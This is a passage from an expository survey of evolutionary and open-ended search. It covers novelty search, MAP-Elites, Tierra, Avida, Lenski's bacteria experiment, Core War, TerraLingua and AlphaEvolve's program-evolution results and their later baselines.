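In the first trial, a copy of the tall, medium-weight robot is light and moves at a speed of 3. It is the slowest robot in the grid, but it stays because its cell was empty. In the second, a copy of the robot with speed 15 is short and reaches 11, so it replaces the robot with speed 9. In the third, a copy of the heavy robot of medium height belongs in the same cell as its parent, but its speed is 5 and it is discarded. In the fourth, the algorithm picks the slow, tall, light robot from the first trial,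 and a shorter copy of it reaches 16, the highest speed so far. A genetic algorithm that made all the robots compete on speed would probably have discarded that parent immediately.

Mouret and Clune found such indirect routes in practice. They evolved neural networks to recognize eight-pixel patterns, sorting the networks on a grid by connection cost and modularity. The ancestors of the best networks often came from distant parts of the grid. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites also found better networks than an evolutionary search for performance alone. Mouret and Clune called these data preliminary, but later work is consistent with them. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), adding a diverse archive to a search that had aimed only for the highest score led it to find a higher one. *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) automatically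 tuned a search's rules purely for fitness, and the resulting search still kept a much more varied population than a standard genetic algorithm.

Island populations preserve variety without needing a description of behavior. The program divides the candidates into several populations, called islands, evolves each one separately, and occasionally copies a few candidates between them. Selection may still make all the candidates on one island alike, but different islands can settle on different solutions, much as separate lines of descent did on Sudholt's landscape with two peaks. Recombination can then combine solutions from different islands, although too much migration effectively merges the islands into a single population.

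Islands help less when nearly all of them get stuck at the same local optimum. The goal-based search solved the hard maze 3 times in 40. At that rate, ten isolated populations would solve it only a little over half the time, using up to ten times the computation. Some current systems that evolve code with language models use islands, archives or both.

### Robots that adapt to damage

A varied archive is especially useful when conditions change after the search has finished. Cully and colleagues' *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes robots that recover from damage in less than two minutes, without diagnosing the fault or having a plan prepared for it. Before the damage occurs, a search maps thousands of ways to move and how well each is expected to perform.

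When a leg breaks, the robot tries a promising gait from the map and measures how well it works. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) explains, a statistical model then updates the gaits' expected performance and picks the next one to test. If a gait that depends on the broken leg fails, the model also lowers its estimates for similar gaits, so the next test is likely to use the legs differently.

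An archive containing only slight variations on the fastest gait would be little help to a damaged robot, since all of them might need the broken leg. A tireless machine can do the long, repetitive part of the search in advance, so the robot needs only a short series of physical trials after the damage.

### What novelty leaves to people

Someone still has to decide which differences count, though in the maze the description of a robot's behavior can be crude. Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical. Novelty search still solved the maze, but it took about three times as many trials. Recording 200 points along each robot's path instead of just the last one made no significant difference.

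But novelty search solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs when it compared behaviors only by distance from the goal. By that measure, a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right route are the same if they are equally far from the goal. A useful description of behavior has to distinguish stepping stones from dead ends, and the features that do this are much harder to identify for a program that conducts research than for a robot in a maze.

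In a large space, most new behavior is worthless. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze so that robots could wander off into empty space, where every stopping place was new. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for goal-based search. Much of its earlier success had depended on the walls, which limited the ways to be different. One remedy is to reward novelty only in candidates that meet a minimum standard, and another is to reward novelty and fitness together. MAP-Elites limits the problem by fixing the grid in advance, but the grid grows quickly as features are added. With ten steps per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million.

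Stanley, Lehman and Soros write in *Open-endedness* (2017) that even the most sophisticated evolutionary algorithms, including those designed to diverge, eventually run out of new things to find in their search space.

Anyone who wants to use the result of novelty search still needs a goal, if only to recognize a solution. The search also doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest using an ordinary fitness function for that step. They warn against concluding that novelty search is better than pursuing objectives.

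Search can sometimes succeed with a better-designed objective alone. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) splits the maze score into separate scores for different regions. It chooses parents by lexicase selection, which applies the scores one at a time in random order and keeps only the best candidates at each step. Candidates that excel in one region can therefore become parents even if their total score is low. With 16 or 64 scores, this method outperformed MAP-Elites, even though it has no explicit mechanism for maintaining diversity.

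### The structure of what a search finds

The route a search takes may also affect how easily its result can be improved. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared Picbreeder's skull network with one that gradient descent had trained to draw the same picture. To make the second network, they converted the evolved one into an equivalent layered network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and trained it until it drew a skull that looked identical to the original.

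The two networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network shows no such symmetry until its final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation" because it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces and unrelated features interfere with one another.

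This matters for evolutionary search because of Altenberg's condition that good parents must be likely to have better offspring. Small changes to the Picbreeder network usually produce another recognizable skull, so a search can build on it. This may be because symmetry appeared first in the skull's ancestry, then a face, and only later a skull, so each stage could reuse the structure of the one before. Evolutionary search can lose this organization too, as gradient descent does. When Woolley and Stanley's evolutionary runs did reach a simple target, their networks were two to four times larger than the originals.

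The evidence comes from networks that each draw one small picture. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that Picbreeder's search is superior to ordinary training, but they suspect similar faults in large language models. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right, which could be because its internal structure is better or because its training covered more cases.

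Later work suggests that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks under different conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) obtained partly similar structure, but only with certain sparse connection patterns and a number of layers suited to each picture.

In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, trained one network to compress the internal activity of another, and rewarded the other network for being easy to compress. The picture-drawing networks became visibly more regular. On a set of arithmetic problems, the fastest version of the method learned to solve unseen cases in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that an open-ended search like Picbreeder's may not be necessary for well-organized networks.

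## Open-ended evolution: can new things keep appearing?

Even a search that rewards novelty eventually runs out of new things to find. Life on Earth has not run out in more than three billion years, going from single cells to forests, insects and brains. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and significant things instead of settling on one result. A machine that improved itself without end would need a search of this kind. Most of the experiments come from artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software. Its researchers first needed a way to tell whether a system was open-ended or just still running.

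### Counting innovations that last

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard's evolutionary activity statistics rest on the idea that a useful innovation stays in use. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, attach a counter to every component of an evolving system. A component can be a gene, a whole genome or, in the fossil record, a family of species. Its counter rises by one for every time step in which it exists. From the counters they compute three numbers:

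- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the sum of all the counters divided by the diversity.
- New activity is the sum of the counters that have only just become high enough to suggest usefulness, also divided by the diversity.

Suppose three components have counters of 1,000, 400 and 10. Diversity is 3 and mean activity is 470. If counters between 300 and 500 mark recent successes, new activity is 400/3, or about 133.

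Some useless components survive for a long time by luck. To allow for this, Bedau and colleagues pair each run with a "neutral shadow", which copies the timing of every birth and death but chooses at random which individuals reproduce and which die. A component that outlasts most of those in the shadow has probably been useful. The researchers then use the statistics to sort evolving systems into three classes.

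| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | bounded | zero | zero | all neutral shadows |
| Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo, at suitable settings |
| Unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

"Unbounded" here means that the quantity keeps growing at least in proportion to time, so one that grows forever but only logarithmically counts as bounded.

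Echo is John Holland's model of evolution, in which agents fight, trade and mate. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate and two other settings across their whole workable range, and diversity always leveled off. In two fossil datasets, one covering 7,111 families and the other 3,358 families of marine animals, diversity kept rising despite mass extinctions. Recent rocks have left more fossils to study than old ones, which exaggerates the rise. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system at the time had unbounded activity.

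Channon's *Passing the ALife test* reported the first system to meet the standard. In this system, Geb, up to 400 simulated organisms with evolved neural networks move around, mate and kill one another. A typical run lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. The small population kept diversity bounded, but mean activity kept rising, which Channon counts as another form of unbounded evolution.

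He then found two weaknesses in the test. First, the shadow drifts away from the real run over time, which makes it a poor standard of comparison. Second, a single component that survives forever can make the mean rise without limit. If there are ten components, that component adds a tenth of a point to the mean at every step, whatever happens to the other nine. When Channon used the median instead, the activity above the shadow's level appeared to be bounded. He considered neither result conclusive, and *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* lists a more rigorous test among the most important open problems in this research.

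### Novelty that an observer can learn

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, use an observer instead of counters. The observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, which can be anything from aircraft designs to game strategies, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

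- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: for every *T* and all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

The first condition means that, however much the observer has seen, some later artifact will be harder to predict. The second means that seeing more of the series always helps the observer predict the rest.

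A television showing random noise fails the first condition. The observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and after that new images are no less predictable than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, each switch may bring a surprise, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the system fails the second condition.

Some trivial systems still meet both conditions. Suppose a drunkard takes a one-meter step to the left or right at random every second, and an observer predicts his position and measures the squared error. The best prediction is always his last known position. After 100 steps, the expected error is 10 for step 110 and 20 for step 120, so later positions are always harder to predict. After 105 steps, the expected error for step 110 falls to 5, so watching longer improves the prediction. Yet the drunkard never does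 anything new. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose how to measure the error, and therefore which features are interesting enough to predict.

They also define open-endedness up to a time horizon, because any real observer watches for a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world. AdA kept acquiring surprising new abilities for about a month of training, but then the novelty began to level off because the tasks were not rich enough and its neural network was too small.

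The two definitions can give different results. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as open-ended because it kept finding winning strategies that surprised human experts, who could still learn from them. But AlphaGo has no population of components that survive or die out, so the activity statistics don't naturally apply to it. A useful gene that spread long ago keeps adding to a system's activity without surprising anyone.

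Both definitions also require someone to choose either the components or the error measure in advance. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that their counters can't directly register a new kind of component. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a simulated society of language models, raises the same difficulty for most definitions, since nobody can fully anticipate how an open-ended system will produce novelty.

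### Tierra and POET

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves in a shared memory. Copying errors create variants, and the programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, a "reaper" deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors to make room for new ones.

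Ray did not write a fitness function, and each program's environment consisted mostly of other programs. Parasites soon evolved that lacked copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Programs immune to the parasites evolved next, followed by parasites that got around the immunity and hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites. Later programs could reproduce only in groups, which were vulnerable to cheats. The single ancestor had tens of thousands of different self-copying descendants, in hundreds of sizes.

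After this early burst, runs tended to settle into variations on the same few strategies. A program in Tierra could gain only by copying itself more efficiently or exploiting its neighbours, because its world contained nothing else to use. *TerraLingua* similarly argues that classic artificial-life systems often stall because their worlds have too little structure for evolution to build on.

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) creates new problems as it runs. It generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, together with the neural networks that control the walkers. It makes altered copies of existing courses and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. From time to time it tries each walker on the other courses, because a walker that learned on one course may be the best starting point for another.

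In the first version of POET, a few numbers described each course, such as the width of its gaps and the height of its stumps. Changing these numbers could make the courses harder, but it could not add a ladder, a door or a second walker. Once the gaps were as wide as any walker could cross, only new mixtures of familiar obstacles remained. A later version used small neural networks to draw the ground, which made the terrain more varied but left the walker's task the same. *TerraLingua* objects that POET still pursues a goal fixed in advance, completing the course.

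### The evolution of EQU in Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* recounts. Its organisms are also self-copying programs, but they can earn extra processor time by doing calculations the researcher has chosen to reward. *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, a 2003 paper by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, used Avida to study how evolution produces something too complicated to arise in one step.

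Their target was a logic function called EQU, short for "equals". It takes two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For the four-bit strings 1100 and 1010, the output is 1001. Avida's programs have one logic instruction, NAND, which gives a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. A program needs at least five NANDs to compute EQU, plus other instructions to move data. The shortest such program that Lenski and colleagues could write had 19 instructions.

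Each population consisted of 3,600 programs, all starting as copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but not compute anything. In the main experiment, programs could earn rewards for nine functions. The two simplest each doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards were multiplied, so a program that performed all nine ran about 34 million times faster.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved in another 50 populations, where EQU earned the same reward but the eight simpler functions earned nothing. This second group tended to have smaller genomes and faster generations, so each population tested more genomes, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million in the first group. The first group produced EQU about once per 27 million genomes tested, while the second tested more than a billion without producing it.

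No single stepping stone was essential for evolving EQU. Lenski and colleagues also ran ten populations in each of 36 environments where one or two of the simpler functions were not rewarded. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, and in 124 of the 360 populations.

Avida records every ancestor, so the researchers could follow one successful line of descent step by step. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change. Of those 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU disabled the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs had that damaged genome, but one of their offspring had the mutation that produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful change in the first EQU program, it could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one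 step earlier, so a search that rejected every lower score would have missed those three routes.

The first EQU program in this line had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for EQU. It also used 22 of those 35 for simpler functions. So although a single mutation completed EQU, most of the necessary code was already there, and selection had preserved much of it because it performed those simpler functions.

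Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate functions, and reply that evolutionary theory requires such intermediates. This is convincing as an answer about biology, but a machine that is supposed to improve without human help can't rely on someone to choose the intermediate rewards. Avida's list of rewards also limits how far its organisms can improve. The lineage the researchers traced could perform all nine rewarded functions by its 306th genetic change. After that, it could improve only by copying itself more efficiently.

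### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

Richard Lenski has also run the best-known evolution experiment with living organisms. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain, in flasks with a small, fixed amount of glucose. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows back a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 75 days they freeze samples, which stay alive, so they can later mix evolved bacteria with their ancestors and compare how fast the two grow. Fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates.

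One might expect bacteria in such a constant environment to reach a peak and stop improving. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compare two curves that earlier researchers had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. Here *w* is average fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations:

- With a ceiling: *w* = 1 + 0.7007 *t*/(*t* + 4431)
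- Without a ceiling: *w* = (0.00515 *t* + 1)<sup>0.0950</sup>

The first curve can never rise above 1.70. The second, a power law, has no upper limit and fitted the data much better. When researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the first curve underestimated the later gains, while the power law predicted them accurately.

Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on new data from more than 1,100 competitions among samples from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1 percent, more than either the power law (3.9 percent) or the curve with a ceiling (1.3 percent) had predicted.

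The gains continue, but under the power law, each further increase of about 24 percent takes about ten times as long as the one before.

| Fitness relative to the ancestor | Generations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 1,750 | 9 months |
| 1.55 | 19,200 | 8 years |
| 1.93 | 194,000 | 80 years |
| 2.40 | 1.9 million | 800 years |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the data. If a machine's search followed the same curve, running it around the clock instead of during working hours would raise fitness by only about 15 percent. A quantity that grew this slowly would also count as bounded under Bedau and colleagues' strict definition.

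*What is adaptation by natural selection* gives two causes that together produce such a curve. A beneficial mutation tends to help less in bacteria that are already fit. The bacteria also don't recombine, so lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, and a beneficial mutation disappears if its lineage loses. Some populations evolved higher mutation rates and improved faster as a result.

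No finite experiment can rule out a ceiling far above the current level. Lenski and colleagues say only that adaptation can continue indefinitely, "or at least for a long time". But they note that even millions of generations ahead, the power law predicts growth rates that some bacteria can already reach in ideal conditions, so the prediction isn't physically absurd.

However, higher fitness is not the same as novelty. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor distinguishes three kinds of novelty. Exploratory novelty rearranges what is already there, as when a simulated creature evolves limbs of a new length. Expansive novelty adds something new of a familiar kind, such as walking where creatures had only slithered. Transformational novelty introduces a new concept, such as flight where all movement had been on the ground.

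Faster growth on glucose is mostly exploratory. But one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the flasks that neither the ancestor nor any other population could use. This change is probably expansive. On The LTEE, the experiment's website, Lenski writes that he had made the environment as simple as possible to limit the opportunity for such changes, and that the bacteria proved him wrong.

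### Conditions for open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues summarize four conditions that Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed as necessary for open-ended evolution. Individuals must meet a minimum standard to reproduce, and their evolution must create new ways of meeting it. Individuals must also make their own decisions about how to interact with the world. The way the system represents them must not limit how complex they can become.

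The last condition suggests that genomes should be able to grow without limit. Avida's genomes could grow from the ancestor's 50 instructions, and the first programs to perform EQU had up to 356. But where only EQU earned a reward, short genomes copied faster and selection did not favor the extra length. Taylor explains that extra genes help only if they can specify new traits. A fixed length isn't much of a restriction in practice either, because fifty instructions of 26 kinds give about 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> programs, far more than any search could visit. Taylor therefore distinguishes theoretical open-endedness from effective open-endedness, which needs to last only as long as anyone can run the system.

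The bacteria kept improving for 60,000 generations in an unchanging environment, so continued improvement doesn't require a changing one. Nor is a changing environment enough to produce significant novelty. POET's courses changed all the time, but only in ways its designers had provided for.

In coevolution, organisms change one another's environment, as Tierra's parasites and hosts did. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports experiments in Avida that support the importance of coevolution. But Tierra had coevolution from the start, and its evolution still leveled off.

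Taylor concludes that the general features of an evolutionary process, such as how individuals reproduce and are selected, can ensure only exploratory open-endedness. The other two kinds depend on what organisms are made of and on the laws of their world. Components that have effects in more than one domain help. A molecule that evolved for its chemistry may also absorb light, which could lead to vision. A simulated molecule has only the properties a programmer gave it, so such accidents are much rarer in software.

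### Coevolving programs in Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. Code and data share that memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions or its own. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolve warriors using a language model to write variants and a MAP-Elites grid to keep them diverse. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Biologists use the name for arms races in which each species must continually adapt just to keep up with the others.

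They first evolved warriors against fixed opponents, with a separate run for each of 294 human-written warriors. Together the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96 percent of the human-written ones, but on average a single evolved warrior did so against only 28 percent. Most had overfitted to the one opponent they evolved against.

The researchers then changed the opponents from round to round. In each round, they ran a search for a warrior that could defeat the winners of previous rounds, then added it to the opponents for the next round. In 96 independent runs, the warriors became better on average at beating or tying with human-written opponents they had never faced. One evolved warrior defeated 80 percent of the human-written ones.

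An arms race can also go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a warrior beats its predecessor but loses to an older one. Such a search would keep producing winners without making overall progress. Testing each new warrior against the last ten winners, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of these three-way cycles by 77 percent.

But the warriors' results against human opponents also grew more similar from run to run and changed less with each round, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The slowdown within a run is partly built into the method. Keeping old opponents stops the search from cycling through the same strategies, but it also makes the task nearly constant, because the newest opponent is one of ten in the tenth round and would be one of a hundred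 in the hundredth. The similarity between runs was more surprising, and suggests that the search was approaching a single general-purpose strategy. On the measured trend, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds, so small changes could continue for a very long time.

### Novelty in a society of language models

*TerraLingua* uses a richer world, a grid where twenty agents, each controlled by a language model, must find food to survive. They can talk, give or steal energy, and have offspring. They can also leave written notes, which other agents can read, edit, carry or destroy. No agent lives for more than 100 steps, but a note can last forever, so knowledge can build up over generations. A second language model reads the records without influencing the agents. It scores each note's novelty from 0 to 5, relative to earlier notes in the same run, and works out which notes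 built on which.

The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps or until every agent was dead.

| Version | Average length of run | Notes per agent | Share of notes scored above 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 steps | 5.31 | 0.21% |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 steps | 9.62 | 0.19% |
| Plentiful food, longer memory | 419 steps | 3.70 | 1.06% |
| Agents unable to read notes | 2,251 steps | 3.29 | 0.12% |

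The agents that were told to be creative wrote the most, but neglected food and reproduction and soon died out. In every version, most notes had no novelty. The version with plentiful food had the largest share of highly novel notes, but its agents built less on earlier notes. Its longest chain of notes, each building on the one before, averaged 102 links, compared with 175 in the standard version. *TerraLingua* concludes that the extra novelty was mostly noise, and that open-endedness requires new things to last and lead to others.

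Critics often say that novelty in artificial worlds is trivial, and some of the scores support them. A note that read "Hello, I'm alive!" received a 5 because it was the first of its kind in that run. Other notes proposed rules for sharing energy, issued commands and declared independence, and some of them shaped what groups of agents did. But a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including manifestos, so a note that is new to the grid may closely resemble text the model was trained on.

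The agents also can't learn the way the bacteria adapted, because the language model's parameters never change. Nor can their notes alter the physical rules of the grid. One note, which scored 4, described an "Energy Sharing Hub" that would transfer ten units of energy when activated, but notes in this world are only text, so it could not transfer anything.

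## Language models as the source of variants

The language model in *TerraLingua* was trained on so much human writing that it was hard to tell which of its notes were new. This does not matter when the goal is a better program, because an evaluator can run the program and measure the result wherever the idea came from. Language-model evolution therefore uses a model to write the variants and leaves the rest of the loop mostly unchanged.

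### Edits that draw on human knowledge

A programmer who wants to improve a program by adding a setting has to add it to a function's definition, pass a value for it where the program calls the function, and use that value in the calculation. Each change alone is useless or makes the program crash. If random mutation makes each change once in 10,000 attempts, it makes all three together once in a trillion, so this is a gap like the one in the Jump function. A language model can make all three in one edit because it has learned from a lot of code in which such changes occur together.

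*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. The model's edit increases the number of processing blocks in the network from three to six and switches to a training method that keeps the parameters small, which helps prevent overfitting. Human researchers had worked out both techniques years earlier, so the model didn't have to discover them by trial and error.

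Most edits written by a language model produce code that runs, unlike most random edits. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026), about 70 percent of the variants passed a quick first test.

Altenberg's condition and the no-free-lunch theorem both require variants that match the problem. When a language model produces the variants, most of that match comes from text and code that people wrote, so the model has less to draw on when a problem resembles nothing in its training data. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) adds literature research to the loop to address this.

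A model can also use more information about each trial than a single score. Valiant's limit on what evolution can learn applies to searches that receive only an overall score, but a prompt can include error messages, running times and the result of each test. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this extra information on programs that failed some of their tests. The model's next attempt passed every test 52 percent of the time with full feedback, but 36 percent of the time when it was given only the number of tests passed and the total score. Final scores were also slightly lower with less feedback, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

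### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, the forerunner of most current systems, in 2023. It evolved short Python functions that constructed mathematical objects or made decisions such as how to pack items into bins. In May 2025, the company announced AlphaEvolve, which extends the method to much larger programs.

The user supplies a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes the evaluator, a function that returns one or more scores, and can add background material such as equations or research papers. The loop then runs as follows:

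1. Draw a parent program from the archive, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions. The prompt can also include advice that a language model wrote, which evolves in an archive of its own.
3. Ask a language model for an edit. The model quotes the exact lines it wants to replace and gives the new ones.
4. Apply the edit and run the evaluator. Easy tests come first, and only candidates that do well go on to harder ones.
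5. Store the new program and its scores in the archive, then return to step 1.

The archive handles selection, combining ideas from MAP-Elites and islands to decide which programs remain available as parents. The inspiration programs allow a kind of recombination in which the model takes an idea from one program and rewrites it to fit another, instead of cutting both at a random point. In the original version, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. Many copies of the loop run at once, so one slow evaluation doesn't hold up the rest.

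Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time per evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many machines |
| Model outputs needed | millions | thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger model | none | better results |

A search that needs thousands of trials instead of millions can use evaluators that require a lot of computing. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing per candidate. At that rate, a thousand machines would need more than eleven years to run a million trials, but only three weeks to run 5,000.

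### AlphaEvolve's results

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications by the school method, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, one more than AlphaEvolve's method.

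The saving grows with matrix size, because the entries of the 4×4 matrix can themselves be blocks. Two 4,096×4,096 matrices allow six levels of blocks, so the new method needs (48/49)<sup>6</sup> times as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 12 percent fewer.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than evolving the method itself. It started from a standard gradient-based program and improved it through 15 successive edits. The edits added rewards for solutions made of whole and half numbers, and random noise to help the program explore. Each version's score depended on the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it achieved them from different random starts.

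Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems where the aim is to construct an object with the best possible properties. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs instead of the constructions themselves. Each program might get 1,000 seconds to improve the best construction so far. Early programs tended to be good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at fine-tuning.

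Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that one search found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. The rule had been in use for more than a year. Another search sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Since Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits, this is a small case of a system speeding up the training of the models it uses.

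The difference between 23 percent and 1 percent is an example of Amdahl's law. The figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent. Further gains have to come from other parts of the process. Shorter training makes the next model cheaper but doesn't in itself make it better at writing edits.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported results in more fields:

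- Improvements to a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent.
- A neural network for planning the flow of power in electricity grids found workable solutions in more than 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent.
- New circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow quantum processor had a tenth of the error of earlier ones.
- In Google's Spanner database, a better rule for merging stored data cut the extra writing to storage by 20 percent.
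- The search found better rules for managing a computer's cache in two days, where earlier work had taken people months.

AlphaEvolve had also improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers and the traveling salesman problem, and had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google selected these successes, so they don't show how often a search fails. They also come from areas where a program can measure the result.

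### Which records still stand

The record of 48 multiplications still stands. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists it as the best known but describes 48 as unlikely to be the minimum. People have since improved the method in other ways. A catalogue at the Université de Lille includes a 2025 variant by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic that also uses 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers.

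The claim that nobody had beaten 49 in 56 years needs qualifying, because *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that a method Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 already multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Winograd's method relies on *ab* being equal to *ba*, which is true of numbers but usually false of matrices, so it doesn't work when the entries are blocks. Novikov and colleagues mention methods like Winograd's in a footnote and claim the record only for methods that work on blocks.

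Later work has beaten several of AlphaEvolve's other mathematical records. One problem is to fit 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve, a similar system from Sakana AI, has reached 2.63598. AlphaEvolve also improved the bound in a problem called the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, have since lowered it to 0.3482, mainly by stating the problem differently.

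### Simpler searches with the same model

These results come from a language model, an archive, a selection rule, an evaluator and a person who set up the problem. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods to find out how much the evolutionary part contributes. Independent sampling gives a model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, randomly selects some that ran, includes them in the next prompt, and repeats this for a few generations. Both methods use scores only to pick the best program at the end, not to choose parents.

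They tested each method on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, using Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts, and a budget of $20 per problem, which paid for 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table gives four of the nine results.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
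|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

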